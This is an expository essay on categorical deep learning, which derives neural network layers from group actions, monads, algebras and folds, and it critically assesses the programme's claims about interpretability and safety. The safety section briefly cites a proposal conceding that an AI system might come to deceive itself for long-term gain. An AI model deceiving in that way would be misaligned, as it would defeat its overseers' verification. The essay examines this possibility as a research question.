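# Categorical deep learning as a route to neural networks that are interpretable by construction

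## The proposal and what it promises

Categorical deep learning is a research programme that derives neural network designs from algebraic structures, using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. It generalises geometric deep learning, an earlier programme that derives designs from symmetries such as rotation. Much of the work is descriptive and seeks one account of the many kinds of network that engineers have found by trial and error. Its founders also hope it will make networks safer, because if a network's design comes from explicit mathematical laws, people may be able to verify what the network does and even decide beforehand what kinds of reasoning it can use.

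A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. The fixed plan of the computation is its architecture, and the adjustable numbers are its weights. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, give a layer small enough to write out. It takes two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and returns two:

(σ(w₁a₁ + b₁), σ(w₂a₁ + w₃a₂ + b₂))

Here σ is a fixed function, and w₁, w₂, w₃, b₁ and b₂ are weights. A network is a long composition of such layers, so it has the form f: P × X → Y, where P is the space of possible weights, X the inputs and Y the outputs. Training sets the weights automatically by searching P. The programmer supplies an input and the desired output, and an error function E measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The training algorithm then replaces the current weights p with p − ε∇ₚE, a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.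 It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over many examples.

A person can inspect five weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, and a complete printout of them would explain almost nothing, although every multiplication in the network is perfectly well understood. Gavranović (2024), in *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, locates the gap at an intermediate scale. Researchers know how bits pass through logic gates and how layers compose, but they lack a good account of the modular parts in between, and knowledge of the lowest level does not let them predict what the whole will do. (Someone who knew the state of every transistor in a laptop would be similarly placed if asked which program was running.)

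One response is to train the network first and explain it afterwards, by testing which parts of an input mattered to an answer or what the internal units respond to. Such an explanation is a hypothesis about a network that nobody designed to be understood, and it can be wrong. The alternative, interpretability by construction, is to restrict the architecture before training so that certain facts about the finished network are known in advance. Barbiero (2026) catalogues current designs of this kind in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, including concept bottlenecks, which route every prediction through concepts that people have named, and Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Those designs name the quantities inside a network, whereas categorical deep learning builds in laws that the network's computation must obey. Knowing these laws may be less informative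 than knowing what the quantities are.

### Categories, functors and commuting diagrams

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. An arrow f from A to B and an arrow g from B to C have a composite, g∘f, from A to C. Every object has an identity arrow, and composing with an identity changes nothing. Composition is also associative, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f. The standard example is the category whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions. The definition does not depend on what the objects contain, so any theorem that follows from it alone also holds when the objects are vector spaces and the arrows are linear maps. This generality is most of the appeal for people who study neural networks, which are compositions of layers.

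A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving identities and composition. For example, the list functor from the category of sets to itself sends each set A to the set List(A) of all finite lists of elements of A. It sends each function f from A to B to the function that applies f to every entry of a list. This preserves composition because applying f to every entry and then g gives the same result as applying g∘f to every entry.

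A diagram of arrows commutes when every route between the same two objects gives the same function. For example, counting the letters of each word in a list and reversing the list can be done in either order. Counting first turns (red, blue) into (3, 4), and reversing that gives (4, 3). Reversing first gives (blue, red), and counting then gives (4, 3) again. The two routes agree for every list of words, so the square they form commutes. If sorting replaces reversal, the square does not commute, because sorting (red, blue) alphabetically and then counting gives (4, 3), while counting and then sorting numerically gives (3, 4).

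A commuting diagram is thus an equation between functions. When one of the functions is a network with weights still to be learned, a designer can use the equation to constrain those weights. Suppose a network computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ from the readings of two interchangeable sensors, and the designer requires that swapping the readings not change the output. The equation w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = w₁a₂ + w₂a₁ holds for all readings only if w₁ = w₂. The network must therefore use one weight in two places, which engineers call weight tying.

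### Where the proposal came from

Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues set out the programme in *Position* (2024). They trace part of it to 2015, when, by their account, the researcher Christopher Olah first conjectured that common network designs correspond to standard ways of processing lists, trees and similar data. Olah put this in the terms of functional programming, which treats a program as a composition of functions and is therefore closely related to category theory.

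Categorical work on deep learning began with training, however. In 2017 Fong and colleagues asked whether two learning algorithms could be joined end to end, as two functions can. They found that the final target alone gives the earlier learner no target of its own, so they added a "request function", by which the later learner passes back the input that would have suited it better. With that addition learning algorithms form a category, and the main theorem presents gradient descent as a functor into it. This means that joining two networks and then training them by one step gives the same update as turning each into a learner and joining the learners. Gavranović later pointed out that the functor was not well defined on the equivalence classes it used, and that it required a condition on error functions that rules out some in common use.

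Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) gave a broader account in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, representing the network, the error function, the learning rate and the update rule as the same kind of object, a "parametric lens", in which predictions travel forwards and corrections backwards. Their Python implementation classified handwritten digits about as accurately as an equivalent model in Keras, a mainstream library. The framework explains how the parts of training fit together, but it does not determine which architecture a designer should train.

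Geometric deep learning addressed the choice of architecture. In *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues complained of a "veritable zoo" of architectures with few unifying principles, and compared the field to geometry in the nineteenth century. In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein unified the various geometries by classifying each according to the transformations that leave its properties unchanged. Bronstein and colleagues proposed to unify network architectures in a similar way, by identifying the symmetries of the data and deriving layers that respect them.

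The 2024 position paper tries to bring these lines of work together. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind and at Symbolica, a start-up that changed direction because of the paper, according to Baez (2025) in *Category Theorists in AI*. They complain that no common theory connects the two ways researchers specify networks. A "top-down" specification states constraints that the network must satisfy, as in geometric deep learning. A "bottom-up" specification lists the operations that the computer will perform, as in PyTorch or JAX code.

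Gavranović and colleagues argue that constraints and programming libraries are each inadequate on their own. A constraint is useful in practice only if someone can work out which layers satisfy it, and for many constraints nobody knows how. Symmetries are also reversible by definition, whereas ordinary algorithms routinely discard information. A route-finder, for example, keeps the shortest path and discards the others. Programming libraries compute gradients and check array shapes automatically, but except in the simplest programs, it is hard to infer from the code alone that a network obeys a general law.

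The proposal uses monads, which describe a kind of operation together with its laws, in a setting where every function carries its weights explicitly. The paper supports it by deriving from one set of definitions both the constraints of geometric deep learning and the layout of recurrent networks, which process sequences one item at a time. It trains no networks. In his thesis of the same year, Gavranović wrote that the field could describe a lot of existing structure but "hasn't quite justified itself with many new insights".

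### The safety claim

Gavranović and colleagues make their claim about safety in two short paragraphs near the end of the position paper. Geometric deep learning can already make a network's output invariant to a protected class such as race or gender, but they want finer control. They hope that categorical logic will clarify how architecture relates to logic, and that their framework will "eventually" let designers specify "the kinds of arguments the neural networks can use" in reaching conclusions. They "thus believe" that this is the right path to AI compliance and safety, and to "not merely explainable, but verifiable AI". This belief rests on those hopes, and the passage gives no example of a network whose permitted arguments anyone has specified.

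Gavranović gives the fuller version in the last chapter of the thesis, as the final and most ambitious of the research directions listed there. Gavranović argues that AI regulation is mostly "retroactive" because no formal language exists for stating in advance what reasoning a model should use, so regulators ask for explanations of decisions it has already made. Categorical deep learning might supply that language. Regulators could then run falsifiable tests of whether a model uses a particular kind of inductive argument, much as they might now test whether its output changes with race.

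*From categorized neural architectures to subexponential proof theory* (2026) aims to derive a logic from a suitably organised family of architectures. It covers only how a network may use its resources, and it states that it does not provide a full logic of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. This is some progress on the logical side, but it is still far from a list of permitted arguments.

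Even the example of protected classes is weaker than it looks, because an invariance guarantee covers only an operation that somebody has written down. If the operation is "change the recorded sex on this loan application", the guarantee is that this change will not affect the decision. The network can still use the applicant's occupation and first name, which the operation leaves unchanged. To exclude those as well, the designer would have to define what it means to change a person's sex throughout the data, and algebra does not supply that definition. The authors say only that invariance deals with inequity "at least partially".

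The argument for safety is that structure gives a constraint, the constraint gives a guarantee, the guarantee gives understanding, and understanding gives safety. In the two-sensor example, the structure is the sensors' interchangeability, the constraint is w₁ = w₂, and the guarantee is that no amount of training can make the output depend on the order of the readings. These steps are mathematical, and they hold as long as the code matches the equations. The step from guarantee to understanding does not follow in the same way, because a guarantee only identifies a class of functions that share a property, and training selects one function from that class for reasons the guarantee does not cover. Understanding, in turn, gives safety only if it extends to what the network would do in untested circumstances.

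The chain could hold at one point and break at the next, so it helps to have a separate standard for each thing it promises. A *structural guarantee* is a property that the architecture gives the network whatever weights it learns. For example, the first output of the small layer at the start of this section never depends on a₂. A *readable mechanism* is more demanding because it requires intermediate quantities whose meaning and effect on the output a person can state correctly. *Safety-relevant transparency* means knowing enough about a network to tell whether it would act harmfully or deceptively in untested cases.

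It is easy to build a system that meets the standard of a structural guarantee and has no readable mechanism. Let h be any large image network, trained to score photographs of moles for signs of cancer, and let r stand for a quarter turn of the photograph. Define a new network f by averaging:

f(x) = ¼[h(x) + h(rx) + h(r²x) + h(r³x)]

Rotating the photograph by a quarter turn only reorders the four terms, since four quarter turns bring it back to where it began. So f(rx) = f(x) exactly, for every photograph and every setting of the weights, and a doctor can rely on that. But h is as opaque as before. It might respond to the edge of the mole, or to the ruler that dermatologists tend to lay beside moles that worry them. The proof that rotation leaves f unchanged holds in both cases.

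Large language models are a similar case. Gavranović and colleagues count self-attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, among the successes of geometric deep learning. They do so because reordering the inputs to plain self-attention reorders the outputs to match, whatever the weights. (Working language models add information about word order, so the whole model does not have this property.) Yet the slide on GPT-4 in Gavranović's April 2024 talk, *Categorical Deep Learning*, reads "completely inscrutable".

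A defender of the programme could reply that safety may not require a readable mechanism if the guarantee directly covers the right behaviour. *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, a March 2024 post from the CyberCat Institute, proposes architectures with a mathematical proof that the trained system will act on preferences chosen by its designer, no matter what it learns. These architectures would be the first line of defence, used alongside supervision and interpretation. The post was a pitch for a project that had no funding at the time, and it acknowledges the main difficulty. A system acts on its own internal model of the world, so a guarantee about its preferences is only as reliable as that model, and a system might also come to deceive itself systematically for long-term gain.

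## Deriving layers from symmetry

The guarantees that researchers understand best come from symmetry. Their derivation begins with a group G, a collection of transformations closed under composition. Composition is associative, G contains an identity e that changes nothing, and every transformation has an inverse in G that undoes it. The four quarter turns of a photograph form a group, as do the shifts of a row of pixels if pixels leaving one end reappear at the other.

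### Monads, algebras and homomorphisms

A monad on the category of sets is an endofunctor M together with a unit map from X to M(X) and a multiplication map from M(M(X)) to M(X) for every set X. In the monad that describes the actions of G, M(X) is G × X, the set of all pairs (g, x). A pair can be read as a piece of data x with an attached instruction g that has not yet been carried out. M sends a function f to the function (g, x) ↦ (g, f(x)), which changes the data and leaves the instruction alone.

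The unit attaches the instruction to do nothing, and the multiplication merges two instructions into one:

x ↦ (e, x)

(g, (h, x)) ↦ (gh, x)

Here gh means h followed by g. Neither map depends on what x is, so each commutes with any function f on the data. Category theorists call such maps natural, and the definition of a monad requires both maps to be natural.

The definition also requires that attaching the empty instruction and then merging changes nothing, whether the empty instruction goes on the outside or the inside. For G × X, (e, (g, x)) merges to (eg, x) and (g, (e, x)) merges to (ge, x), and both equal (g, x). With three instructions, the order of merging must not matter. In (g, (h, (k, x))), merging the outer two first gives ((gh)k, x), while merging the inner two first gives (g(hk), x). These are equal because composition in a group is associative. The laws of this monad are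 therefore the group's identity and associativity laws in a different notation.

So far nothing has happened to any data. Gavranović and colleagues describe the monad as a formal theory of group actions, and use algebras to execute the actions. An algebra for M consists of a carrier set A and a map from M(A) to A. With G × X, the map takes a pair (g, x) and returns an element of A; call it g·x. The map must respect the unit and the multiplication. Carrying out the empty instruction must return the data unchanged, and carrying out h and then g must give the same result as merging them and carrying out gh:

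e·x = x

g·(h·x) = (gh)·x

These two equations are the standard definition of a group action, so the algebras of this monad are exactly the actions of G. For example, suppose G contains only the identity e and a swap s, with ss = e, and A is the set of pairs of numbers. Letting s exchange the two numbers gives an algebra. Letting s overwrite the first number with the second does not, because applying s twice turns (3, 5) into (5, 5), while ss = e requires the result to be (3, 5).

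A homomorphism from an algebra A to an algebra B is a function f for which a certain square commutes. Both routes round the square start from a pair (g, x). One route carries out the instruction in A and then applies f, which gives f(g·x). The other applies f to the data, which gives (g, f(x)), and then carries out the instruction in B, which gives g·f(x). The square commutes when

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

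for every g and x. This is the definition of equivariance, so the homomorphisms are exactly the equivariant maps. Crescenzi (2024), in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, a survey thesis, states the whole correspondence as a proposition and proves it in one sentence, by comparing the equations. Gavranović called the translation "in many ways, a trivial step". What it adds is generality, since the definitions of algebra and homomorphism apply to every monad and geometric deep learning uses only the monads that come from groups.

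### Two pixels

The equivariance equation is not yet a layer that anyone could program. To get one, Gavranović and colleagues require f to be linear, so that f is a matrix of weights and the equation becomes a condition on the entries. Their worked example is an image of two pixels, (x₁, x₂), with the group whose only non-trivial element swaps them. A general linear layer on this image has four weights:

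(x₁, x₂) ↦ (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, w₃x₁ + w₄x₂)

Swapping the pixels and then applying the layer gives (w₁x₂ + w₂x₁, w₃x₂ + w₄x₁). Applying the layer and then swapping the outputs gives (w₃x₁ + w₄x₂, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The two results must agree for every image, so the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ must match, which requires w₂ = w₃ and w₁ = w₄. If a and b stand for the two weights that remain, the matrix is [[a, b], [b, a]] and the layer is

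(x₁, x₂) ↦ (ax₁ + bx₂, bx₁ + ax₂)

With a = 2 and b = 1, the layer sends (3, 5) to (11, 13) and (5, 3) to (13, 11). Crescenzi requires only that the matrix be symmetric, which is too weak. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, 2]] is symmetric, but it sends (3, 5) to (3, 10) and (5, 3) to (5, 6). The diagonal entries must also be equal.

Adding the two outputs gives (a + b)(x₁ + x₂), and subtracting the second from the first gives (a − b)(x₁ − x₂). The layer therefore multiplies the sum of the pixels by a + b and their difference by a − b, and does nothing else. With a = 2 and b = 1, it triples the overall brightness and leaves the contrast unchanged. For example, it maps (3, 5) to (11, 13), so the sum rises from 8 to 24 and the difference stays at −2. Both quantities have a plain meaning, and a person can state exactly what the layer does to each, so the symmetry provides a small, readable mechanism as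 well as a guarantee.

That reading holds only for one linear layer, or for several with nothing between them. In practice, networks put a nonlinear function between layers, commonly max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to each pixel and then swapping the pixels gives the same result as swapping them first, so the network stays equivariant. But the function mixes the sum with the difference. For example, it turns the image (1, −1), with sum 0 and difference 2, into (1, 0), with sum 1 and difference 1. The brightness that reaches the next layer therefore depends partly on the contrast of the original image.

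The invariant case uses the same diagram, except that the swap does nothing to the outputs, so the equation becomes f(g·x) = f(x). Each output must then meet the same condition as the two-sensor network, so w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄, and the outputs are w₁(x₁ + x₂) and w₃(x₁ + x₂). An invariant linear layer therefore discards the difference x₁ − x₂, and a designer may as well keep a single output. The two outputs can be different multiples of the sum under the equation Gavranović and colleagues give, although they write that the two output pixels will be the same.

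An invariant network can compute the size of the contrast between the two pixels, |x₁ − x₂|, which no invariant linear layer can do. One such network applies the equivariant layer with a = 1 and b = −1, applies max(0, z) to each output, and adds the two results. The image (3, 5) becomes (−2, 2), then (0, 2), then 2. The swapped image (5, 3) also gives 2.

The general recipe of geometric deep learning combines equivariant layers, nonlinearities and a final invariant step, and a designer may add steps that coarsen the data. Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, explains the recipe with a photograph of a dog. If the dog moves across the picture, the internal filter that detects it should move with it, so the layers should be equivariant to shifts. Whether the picture contains a dog should not depend on where the dog is, so the last step should be invariant.

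### From two positions to many

A general linear map on a row of n positions has n² weights, where W(i, j) is the weight from input j to output i. Jespersen works out which of these maps commute with shifts. Equivariance requires W(i − s, j − s) = W(i, j) for every shift s, so the weight depends only on the difference i − j, and n different weights remain. For three positions, the rows of the matrix are (a, c, b), (b, a, c) and (c, b, a), each the row above moved one step to the right.

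Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Multiplying by it slides one fixed pattern of weights along the row, which is a convolution, the basic operation of image networks. The converse also holds, and Bronstein and colleagues use this to define convolution as the linear operation that commutes with shifts. Engineers had been using convolutions for decades before anyone presented them this way, so the derivation explains a design that was already successful. But as Jespersen points out, the argument permits a pattern as wide as the whole image, whereas practical networks use small ones, such as three pixels by three. That choice rests on a separate assumption about scale.

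The sum-and-difference reading also extends to signals with more than two pixels. *Discovering Transforms* (2018), a tutorial on circulant matrices, derives the discrete Fourier transform from the shift operation. The transform writes a signal as a combination of waves of different frequencies, and every circulant matrix acts on each wave separately. A linear shift-equivariant layer can therefore strengthen, weaken or displace a wave, but it cannot turn one frequency into another. With two pixels, the only waves are the constant one and the alternating one, and their coefficients are proportional to the sum and the difference of the pixel values.

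Permutations impose a much stronger condition. If the inputs form a set with no natural order, the layer should commute with every reordering. A reordering can carry any position to any other, so all the weights from a position to itself must be equal. It can also carry any pair of distinct positions to any other such pair, so all the remaining weights must be equal as well. No reordering turns a pair of distinct positions into a single position repeated, and the two values can therefore differ. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that the layer must have the form

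yᵢ = λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + … + xₙ)

before the nonlinearity. Each output combines its own input with the total. The two-pixel layer with a = 2 and b = 1 is the case λ = 1, γ = 1.

*Revisiting Multi-Permutation Equivariance through the Lens of Irreducible Representations* (2024) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read. In the notation above, the layer multiplies the mean of the inputs by λ + nγ and each deviation from the mean by λ. With λ = 2 and γ = 1, the inputs 2, 4 and 9 have mean 5 and deviations −3, −1 and 4. The layer multiplies the mean by 5 and the deviations by 2, giving 19, 23 and 33. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) also derives the two weights from Schur's lemma, which implies that a linear map respecting a symmetry cannot mix parts of the data that transform in different ways. Reordering the inputs leaves the mean unchanged but reorders the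 deviations, so the layer has to treat them separately.

The table gives the number of free weights in a linear layer with one number at each position, first in general and then for a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image.

| The layer must commute with | Free weights, n positions | Free weights, 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | n² | 614,656 |
| all shifts | n | 784 |
| all reorderings | 2 | 2 |

Having fewer parameters does not necessarily make a layer better. For example, a layer that commutes with every reordering of the pixels cannot distinguish a pixel's neighbours from pixels on the far side of the image. Jespersen advises imposing all the symmetries that the data have and no others. A person has to choose the symmetry group before using algebra to derive its consequences.

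Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*, extended the count to graphs, where the data are numbers attached to pairs of nodes. Each weight connects an input pair (i, j) to an output pair (k, l). Renumbering the nodes preserves only which of the four indices are equal, so weights with the same pattern of equal indices must be the same. Four indices have 15 possible patterns, so the layer has 15 weights, whatever the size of the graph. For a graph of 40 nodes, a general linear map would have 2,560,000 weights. An invariant layer has two weights, one for the total over the diagonal pairs (i, i) and one for the total over the rest.

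### Channels

All these counts assume one number at each position. In practice each position has a list of numbers, which engineers call channels. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue, while the inner layers of a network commonly have hundreds. A reordering moves whole lists from place to place and does nothing inside them. The two weights λ and γ then become two matrices, as Zaheer and colleagues note, and the layer is

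yᵢ = Λxᵢ + Γ(x₁ + … + xₙ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are lists. This layer is permutation-equivariant for every choice of Λ and Γ. According to the general formula that Maron and colleagues proved, a layer from 512 channels to 512 has 2 × 512 × 512 = 524,288 free weights, plus 512 constant terms. For a set of 100 items, an unrestricted linear layer of the same width would have about 2.6 billion. The symmetry removes 4,999 of every 5,000 weights, and places no restriction at all on those that remain.

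The approach's main weakness for interpretation is that symmetry ties positions together but doesn't determine what the channels mean. Any trained layer is certain to multiply the mean list by Λ + nΓ and each deviation by Λ. This leaves the matrices Λ and Γ, with 262,144 entries each, still to be explained.

Zaheer and colleagues used a network of this family to estimate the redshifts of galaxies, which indicate how far away they are. Each galaxy was described by 17 measurements of its light, and the galaxies in each cluster formed a set. The average error was 0.023, compared with 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.025 for an established astronomical method. Astronomers know what the 17 input channels mean because they made the measurements, but after one layer each channel is a learned mixture of these measurements that nobody chose or named.

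Equivariance cannot determine which set of channels is the meaningful one. The 512 channels after one linear layer can be mixed by an invertible matrix if the next linear layer begins by applying the inverse. The network still computes the same function, and each layer is still equivariant. A nonlinearity between the layers rules out most such matrices, but only because it acts on each channel separately, which is unrelated to the symmetry between positions.

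Some groups do act on the channels. If three channels hold the components of a force, rotating the scene must rotate those three numbers together, whereas a channel that holds an energy must stay the same. Designers who build in rotations therefore know which internal quantities behave as vectors and which as plain numbers. This knowledge is coarse. Designers cannot tell from the symmetry whether three channels have come to represent a force or a velocity, because both rotate in the same way.

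Jespersen claims that graph networks are more interpretable than other architectures because their workings are physically intuitive. This claim needs the same qualification. In a graph that joins nearby galaxies, the nodes and edges stand for things an astronomer can name, and the wiring shows which galaxies can influence which in a single step. But learned functions produce the messages that pass along the edges, and the wiring does not show what those messages contain.

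### Rederived architectures and unsolved constraints

In an appendix, Gavranović and colleagues apply the same template to three established designs. For graph networks, the group consists of the reorderings of n nodes. The input algebra contains the node values and the adjacency matrix, which records the edges between nodes, and a reordering rearranges both. The output algebra contains only node values, because such networks usually leave the edges unchanged. The example shows why the definition of a homomorphism allows the two algebras to differ.

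Spherical convolutional networks process data on a sphere, and their symmetry group is the group of rotations of three-dimensional space. The first layer maps a function on the sphere to a function on the rotations, because a filter can sit at any point on the sphere and face in any direction. Later layers map functions on the rotations to functions on the rotations. These later layers are a case of the third design, group convolutional networks, in which the data are a function ψ on the group and a group element g sends ψ to the function h ↦ ψ(g⁻¹h).

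For each design, the appendix specifies the group, the two carriers and the two actions, and draws the square that must commute. It does not solve for the layers, but refers readers to the earlier papers that did. The 2024 paper therefore unifies the specification of these networks. It works out the weights for only one of its symmetry examples, the two-pixel image.

Finding the weights is often the hard part, although Gavranović and colleagues point to software libraries with ready-made layers for permutations and for the rigid motions of space. A layer that includes only some of the weights the symmetry allows can keep the structural guarantee and still fail at a task. Maron and colleagues compared their 15-weight layer with a 4-weight layer that Hartford and colleagues had designed for tables whose rows and columns can be reordered independently. Both layers are equivariant to renumbering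 the nodes of a graph. When the task was to copy the diagonal of a 40 × 40 matrix and set everything else to zero, the network with 15-weight layers had an error of 0.000008. The network with 4-weight layers had an error of 0.81, worse than the 0.21 that comes from always predicting the average.

The derivations also cover only linear layers, one at a time. Zaheer and colleagues describe a variant of their layer that uses the largest input instead of the total of the inputs. It is permutation-equivariant and worked better in some applications, but it is not linear, so it does not follow from the two-weight theorem. Self-attention can also be shown to be equivariant, but it cannot be derived by solving for a matrix. The usual route to graph networks also goes beyond the linear result. Jespersen starts from the theorem that a linear layer must combine each item with a shared total, then restricts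 the total to neighbouring nodes and replaces both parts with learned functions. These last two steps are design choices that generalise the linear form, and the theorem does not require them.

Gavranović and colleagues criticise geometric deep learning for rarely trying to explain the choice of nonlinearity, which can matter a great deal to performance. They believe their framework should lead to a theory that explains it. But their own derivation of weight tying from symmetry does not explain that choice either, because it works in the category of vector spaces and linear maps. They introduce Para partly to remove this restriction. Its arrows are functions with explicit weights and need not be linear.

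Gavranović calls the restriction to invertible operations a "major flaw". The definitions in this section do not need that restriction, because the monad laws use only the identity and associativity of G. For example, if we replace ss = e with ss = s, the rule that overwrites one number with another becomes an algebra.

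## Deriving recurrent and tree-structured networks from data types

A network that reads a sentence word by word takes in one item at a time. Adding an item to a list is not a symmetry, because a symmetry must be invertible and an empty list has no item to remove. To cover such cases, Gavranović and colleagues drop the monad laws and start with plain endofunctors.

### Lists, trees and folds

For lists with entries from a set A, the endofunctor sends a set X to 1 + A × X. Here 1 is a set with a single element, •, and + is disjoint union, so an element of 1 + A × X is either • or a pair (a, x). An algebra for this endofunctor is a carrier X with a map from 1 + A × X to X, which need not satisfy any equations. The map consists of a starting value r₀, the image of •, and a function r₁ that turns an entry a and a value x into a new value.

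Lists themselves form such an algebra. The starting value is the empty list, which programmers call Nil, and the step is Cons, which puts an entry at the front of a list. A homomorphism f from lists to another algebra must give the same result by both routes round the square, so

f(Nil) = r₀

f(Cons(a, t)) = r₁(a, f(t))

A function that satisfies these equations is a fold. Suppose the entries and values are numbers, the starting value is 0, and the step is h + 0.5s, where h is the new entry and s is the value so far. The fold of [2, 4, 6] starts with the last entry. The 6 gives 6 + 0 = 6, the 4 gives 4 + 3 = 7, and the 2 gives 2 + 3.5 = 5.5. Adding 10 to the front of the list then gives 10 + 2.75 = 12.75, without revisiting the other entries.

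The equation for Cons has the same form as equivariance. If a·t means "put a at the front of t" and a·x means r₁(a, x), the equation becomes f(a·t) = a·f(t). As with a symmetry, an operation on the input has a corresponding operation on the output. But neither operation needs an inverse, so r₁ can discard any amount of information.

The learnable part also differs from the two-pixel example, where the designer fixed both swaps and the unknown weights were in f. For lists, each choice of start r₀ and step r₁ has exactly one homomorphism, so the equations determine f, and a network can learn only r₀ and r₁.

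A designer can impose further laws on the step. *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles* (Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues, 2023) gives the length of a list and the product of its entries as examples of folds that come from a monoid, which is like a group but need not have inverses. A computer can calculate these folds by splitting the list into pieces, folding each piece separately and combining the results. The step h + 0.5s does not allow this, because the results for the pieces do not determine the result for the whole list. The lists [6] and [4, 4] both fold to 6, but with a 2 at the end they fold to 7 and 6.5.

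Trees need only a different endofunctor. A binary tree with labels at its leaves is either a leaf or a pair of smaller trees, which gives A + X × X. An algebra now has a map r₀ for leaves and a map r₁ that merges two values, and the fold equations are

f(Leaf(a)) = r₀(a)

f(Node(l, r)) = r₁(f(l), f(r))

Let r₀ return the label and let r₁(x, y) be x + 0.5y. Joining 2 to 4 first gives 4, and joining that result to 6 gives 7. Joining 4 to 6 first gives 7, and joining 2 to that result gives 5.5. The same labels in the same order can therefore give different answers, because the computation follows the shape of the tree. Recursive neural networks work this way, for example by combining the words of a sentence along its grammatical structure. Other endofunctors, such as 1 + A × X × X for trees with labels at the branching points, give other wirings.

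### Networks that answer as they run

A fold returns one answer after it reads a finite list, whereas a control system must respond while its input is still arriving. Gavranović and colleagues model such systems with coalgebras, whose map goes the other way, from X to F(X). Their main example is the Mealy machine, which George Mealy described in 1955 for designing circuits. The machine takes its current state and an input and returns an output and a new state. Here F(X) is the set of functions from inputs to pairs of an output and a state.

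For example, suppose a Mealy machine starts in state 0, and each input i changes its state s to i + 0.5s. It outputs "high" if the new state exceeds 4 and "low" otherwise. The inputs 2, 4 and 6 then give the states 2, 5 and 8.5, and the outputs "low", "high" and "high". A recurrent network has the same form, but the map from state and input to new state and output has learned weights. Gavranović and colleagues remark that researchers seldom describe recurrent networks as learnable Mealy machines. Unlike a fold, which always finishes, a Mealy machine may run forever, but it is guaranteed to produce an output for every input.

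A coalgebra homomorphism into the set of all Mealy machines sends each state to its future behaviour, meaning the outputs that would follow any sequence of inputs. This behaviour does not depend on how the machine stores its state. A machine that stores twice the number and compares it with 8 behaves identically to the one above, so the two have the same image. As with channels, the algebra does not determine what the numbers mean.

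### Weights and weight tying

In one of the paper's linear examples, a machine with no input multiplies its state by w_o to get an output and by w_n to get the next state. From the state x, its outputs are w_o·x, w_o·w_n·x, w_o·w_n²·x and so on. The structure therefore reduces an infinite row of weights to two free numbers, w_o and w_n. Real recurrent networks are rarely linear, but Para also allows nonlinear maps.

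The objects of Para are sets. An arrow from A to B is a pair (P, f), where P is a set of weights and f is any function from P × A to B. To compose it with an arrow (Q, g) from B to C, one feeds the output of f into g and keeps both sets of weights:

(q, p, a) ↦ g(q, f(p, a))

Composing two layers with 1,000 weights each therefore gives an arrow with 2,000 weights. Para also has arrows between arrows, called reparameterisations, which make it a 2-category. A function r from P′ to P turns f into the function (p′, a) ↦ f(r(p′), a), which computes its weights from p′ using r and then applies f as before.

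Weight tying is reparameterisation by the copy map, which sends p to (p, p). Suppose one step multiplies its input by p and the next multiplies by q. Together they compute q(px), with two free weights. If the copy map supplies both weights, they compute p(px) = p²x, with one free weight. The tied network can compute fewer functions, since the untied network reverses the sign of x when q = 1 and p = −1, but p²x cannot do this for any real p. The derivative of p²x with respect to p is 2px, the sum of a contribution px from each step, so gradient descent updates the shared weight using the combined contributions of every step that uses it.

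In Para the tie is itself an arrow, whereas symmetry produced it only as the solution of an equation.

### From one cell to a whole network

A recurrent network repeats one small network, known as a cell. In Para, a cell is an algebra for the list endofunctor whose carrier is the set of hidden states. It has a part that produces an initial state from the weights and a part that turns the weights, an entry and a state into a new state. Running it along a list gives

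f(p, Nil) = cell₀(p)

f(p, Cons(a, t)) = cell₁(p, a, f(p, t))

with the same p at every step. (For trees, the paper's description of the cell omits the leaf's label from the leaf map, but this must be a slip, because the code that follows includes it.)

Comparing the two routes round the homomorphism square shows why the weights must be tied. One route adds a to the list and then runs f, which takes one set of weights. The other runs f on the shorter list with weights p and then applies the cell with weights q. The routes cannot be equal in Para, because the first has weight space P and the second has P × P. But the copy map converts the second route into the first by setting q equal to p. Category theorists call a square lax when it has a specified arrow from one route to the other instead of an equality. A lax algebra relaxes the laws of a monad's algebra in the same way.

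The free monad accounts for the repetition. Applying the list endofunctor twice to X gives 1 + A × (1 + A × X), whose elements are the empty list, the lists with one entry, and the pairs of entries followed by an element of X. Each further application allows one more entry. Repeating this without end gives the free monad, and for ordinary functions its algebras correspond exactly to the algebras of the endofunctor. Choosing one step therefore determines how to process lists of every finite length.

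When weights are included, the results are less complete. Gavranović and colleagues prove that, for the monads on Para that they consider, a lax algebra makes its weight space a comonoid, which is an object with a map that copies and a map that discards. Copying and then discarding either copy must restore the original, and repeated copying must give the same result whichever copy is copied again. For ordinary sets, only exact duplication satisfies these laws. If copying sends p to (u, v), discarding either component must leave p, so u and v both equal p. The theorem thus gives a reason for sharing a weight exactly, which engineers had already adopted as a technique.

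The general step from one cell with weights to the whole network is only a conjecture in the paper. It would require the lax algebras of an endofunctor to correspond to those of its free monad. For lists, trees, streams and two kinds of automaton, the paper gives the unrolled network directly.

The derivation determines how the network is wired. The cell runs once per entry, in order, with the same weights, and anything the network retains from earlier entries must pass through the state. In the numerical example, [2, 4, 6] and [5.5] lead to the same state, so no later entry can make the fold treat them differently. An investigator therefore knows where the network's memory is, but this may be a weak constraint, since a state big enough to store the whole list doesn't limit what the network can retain.

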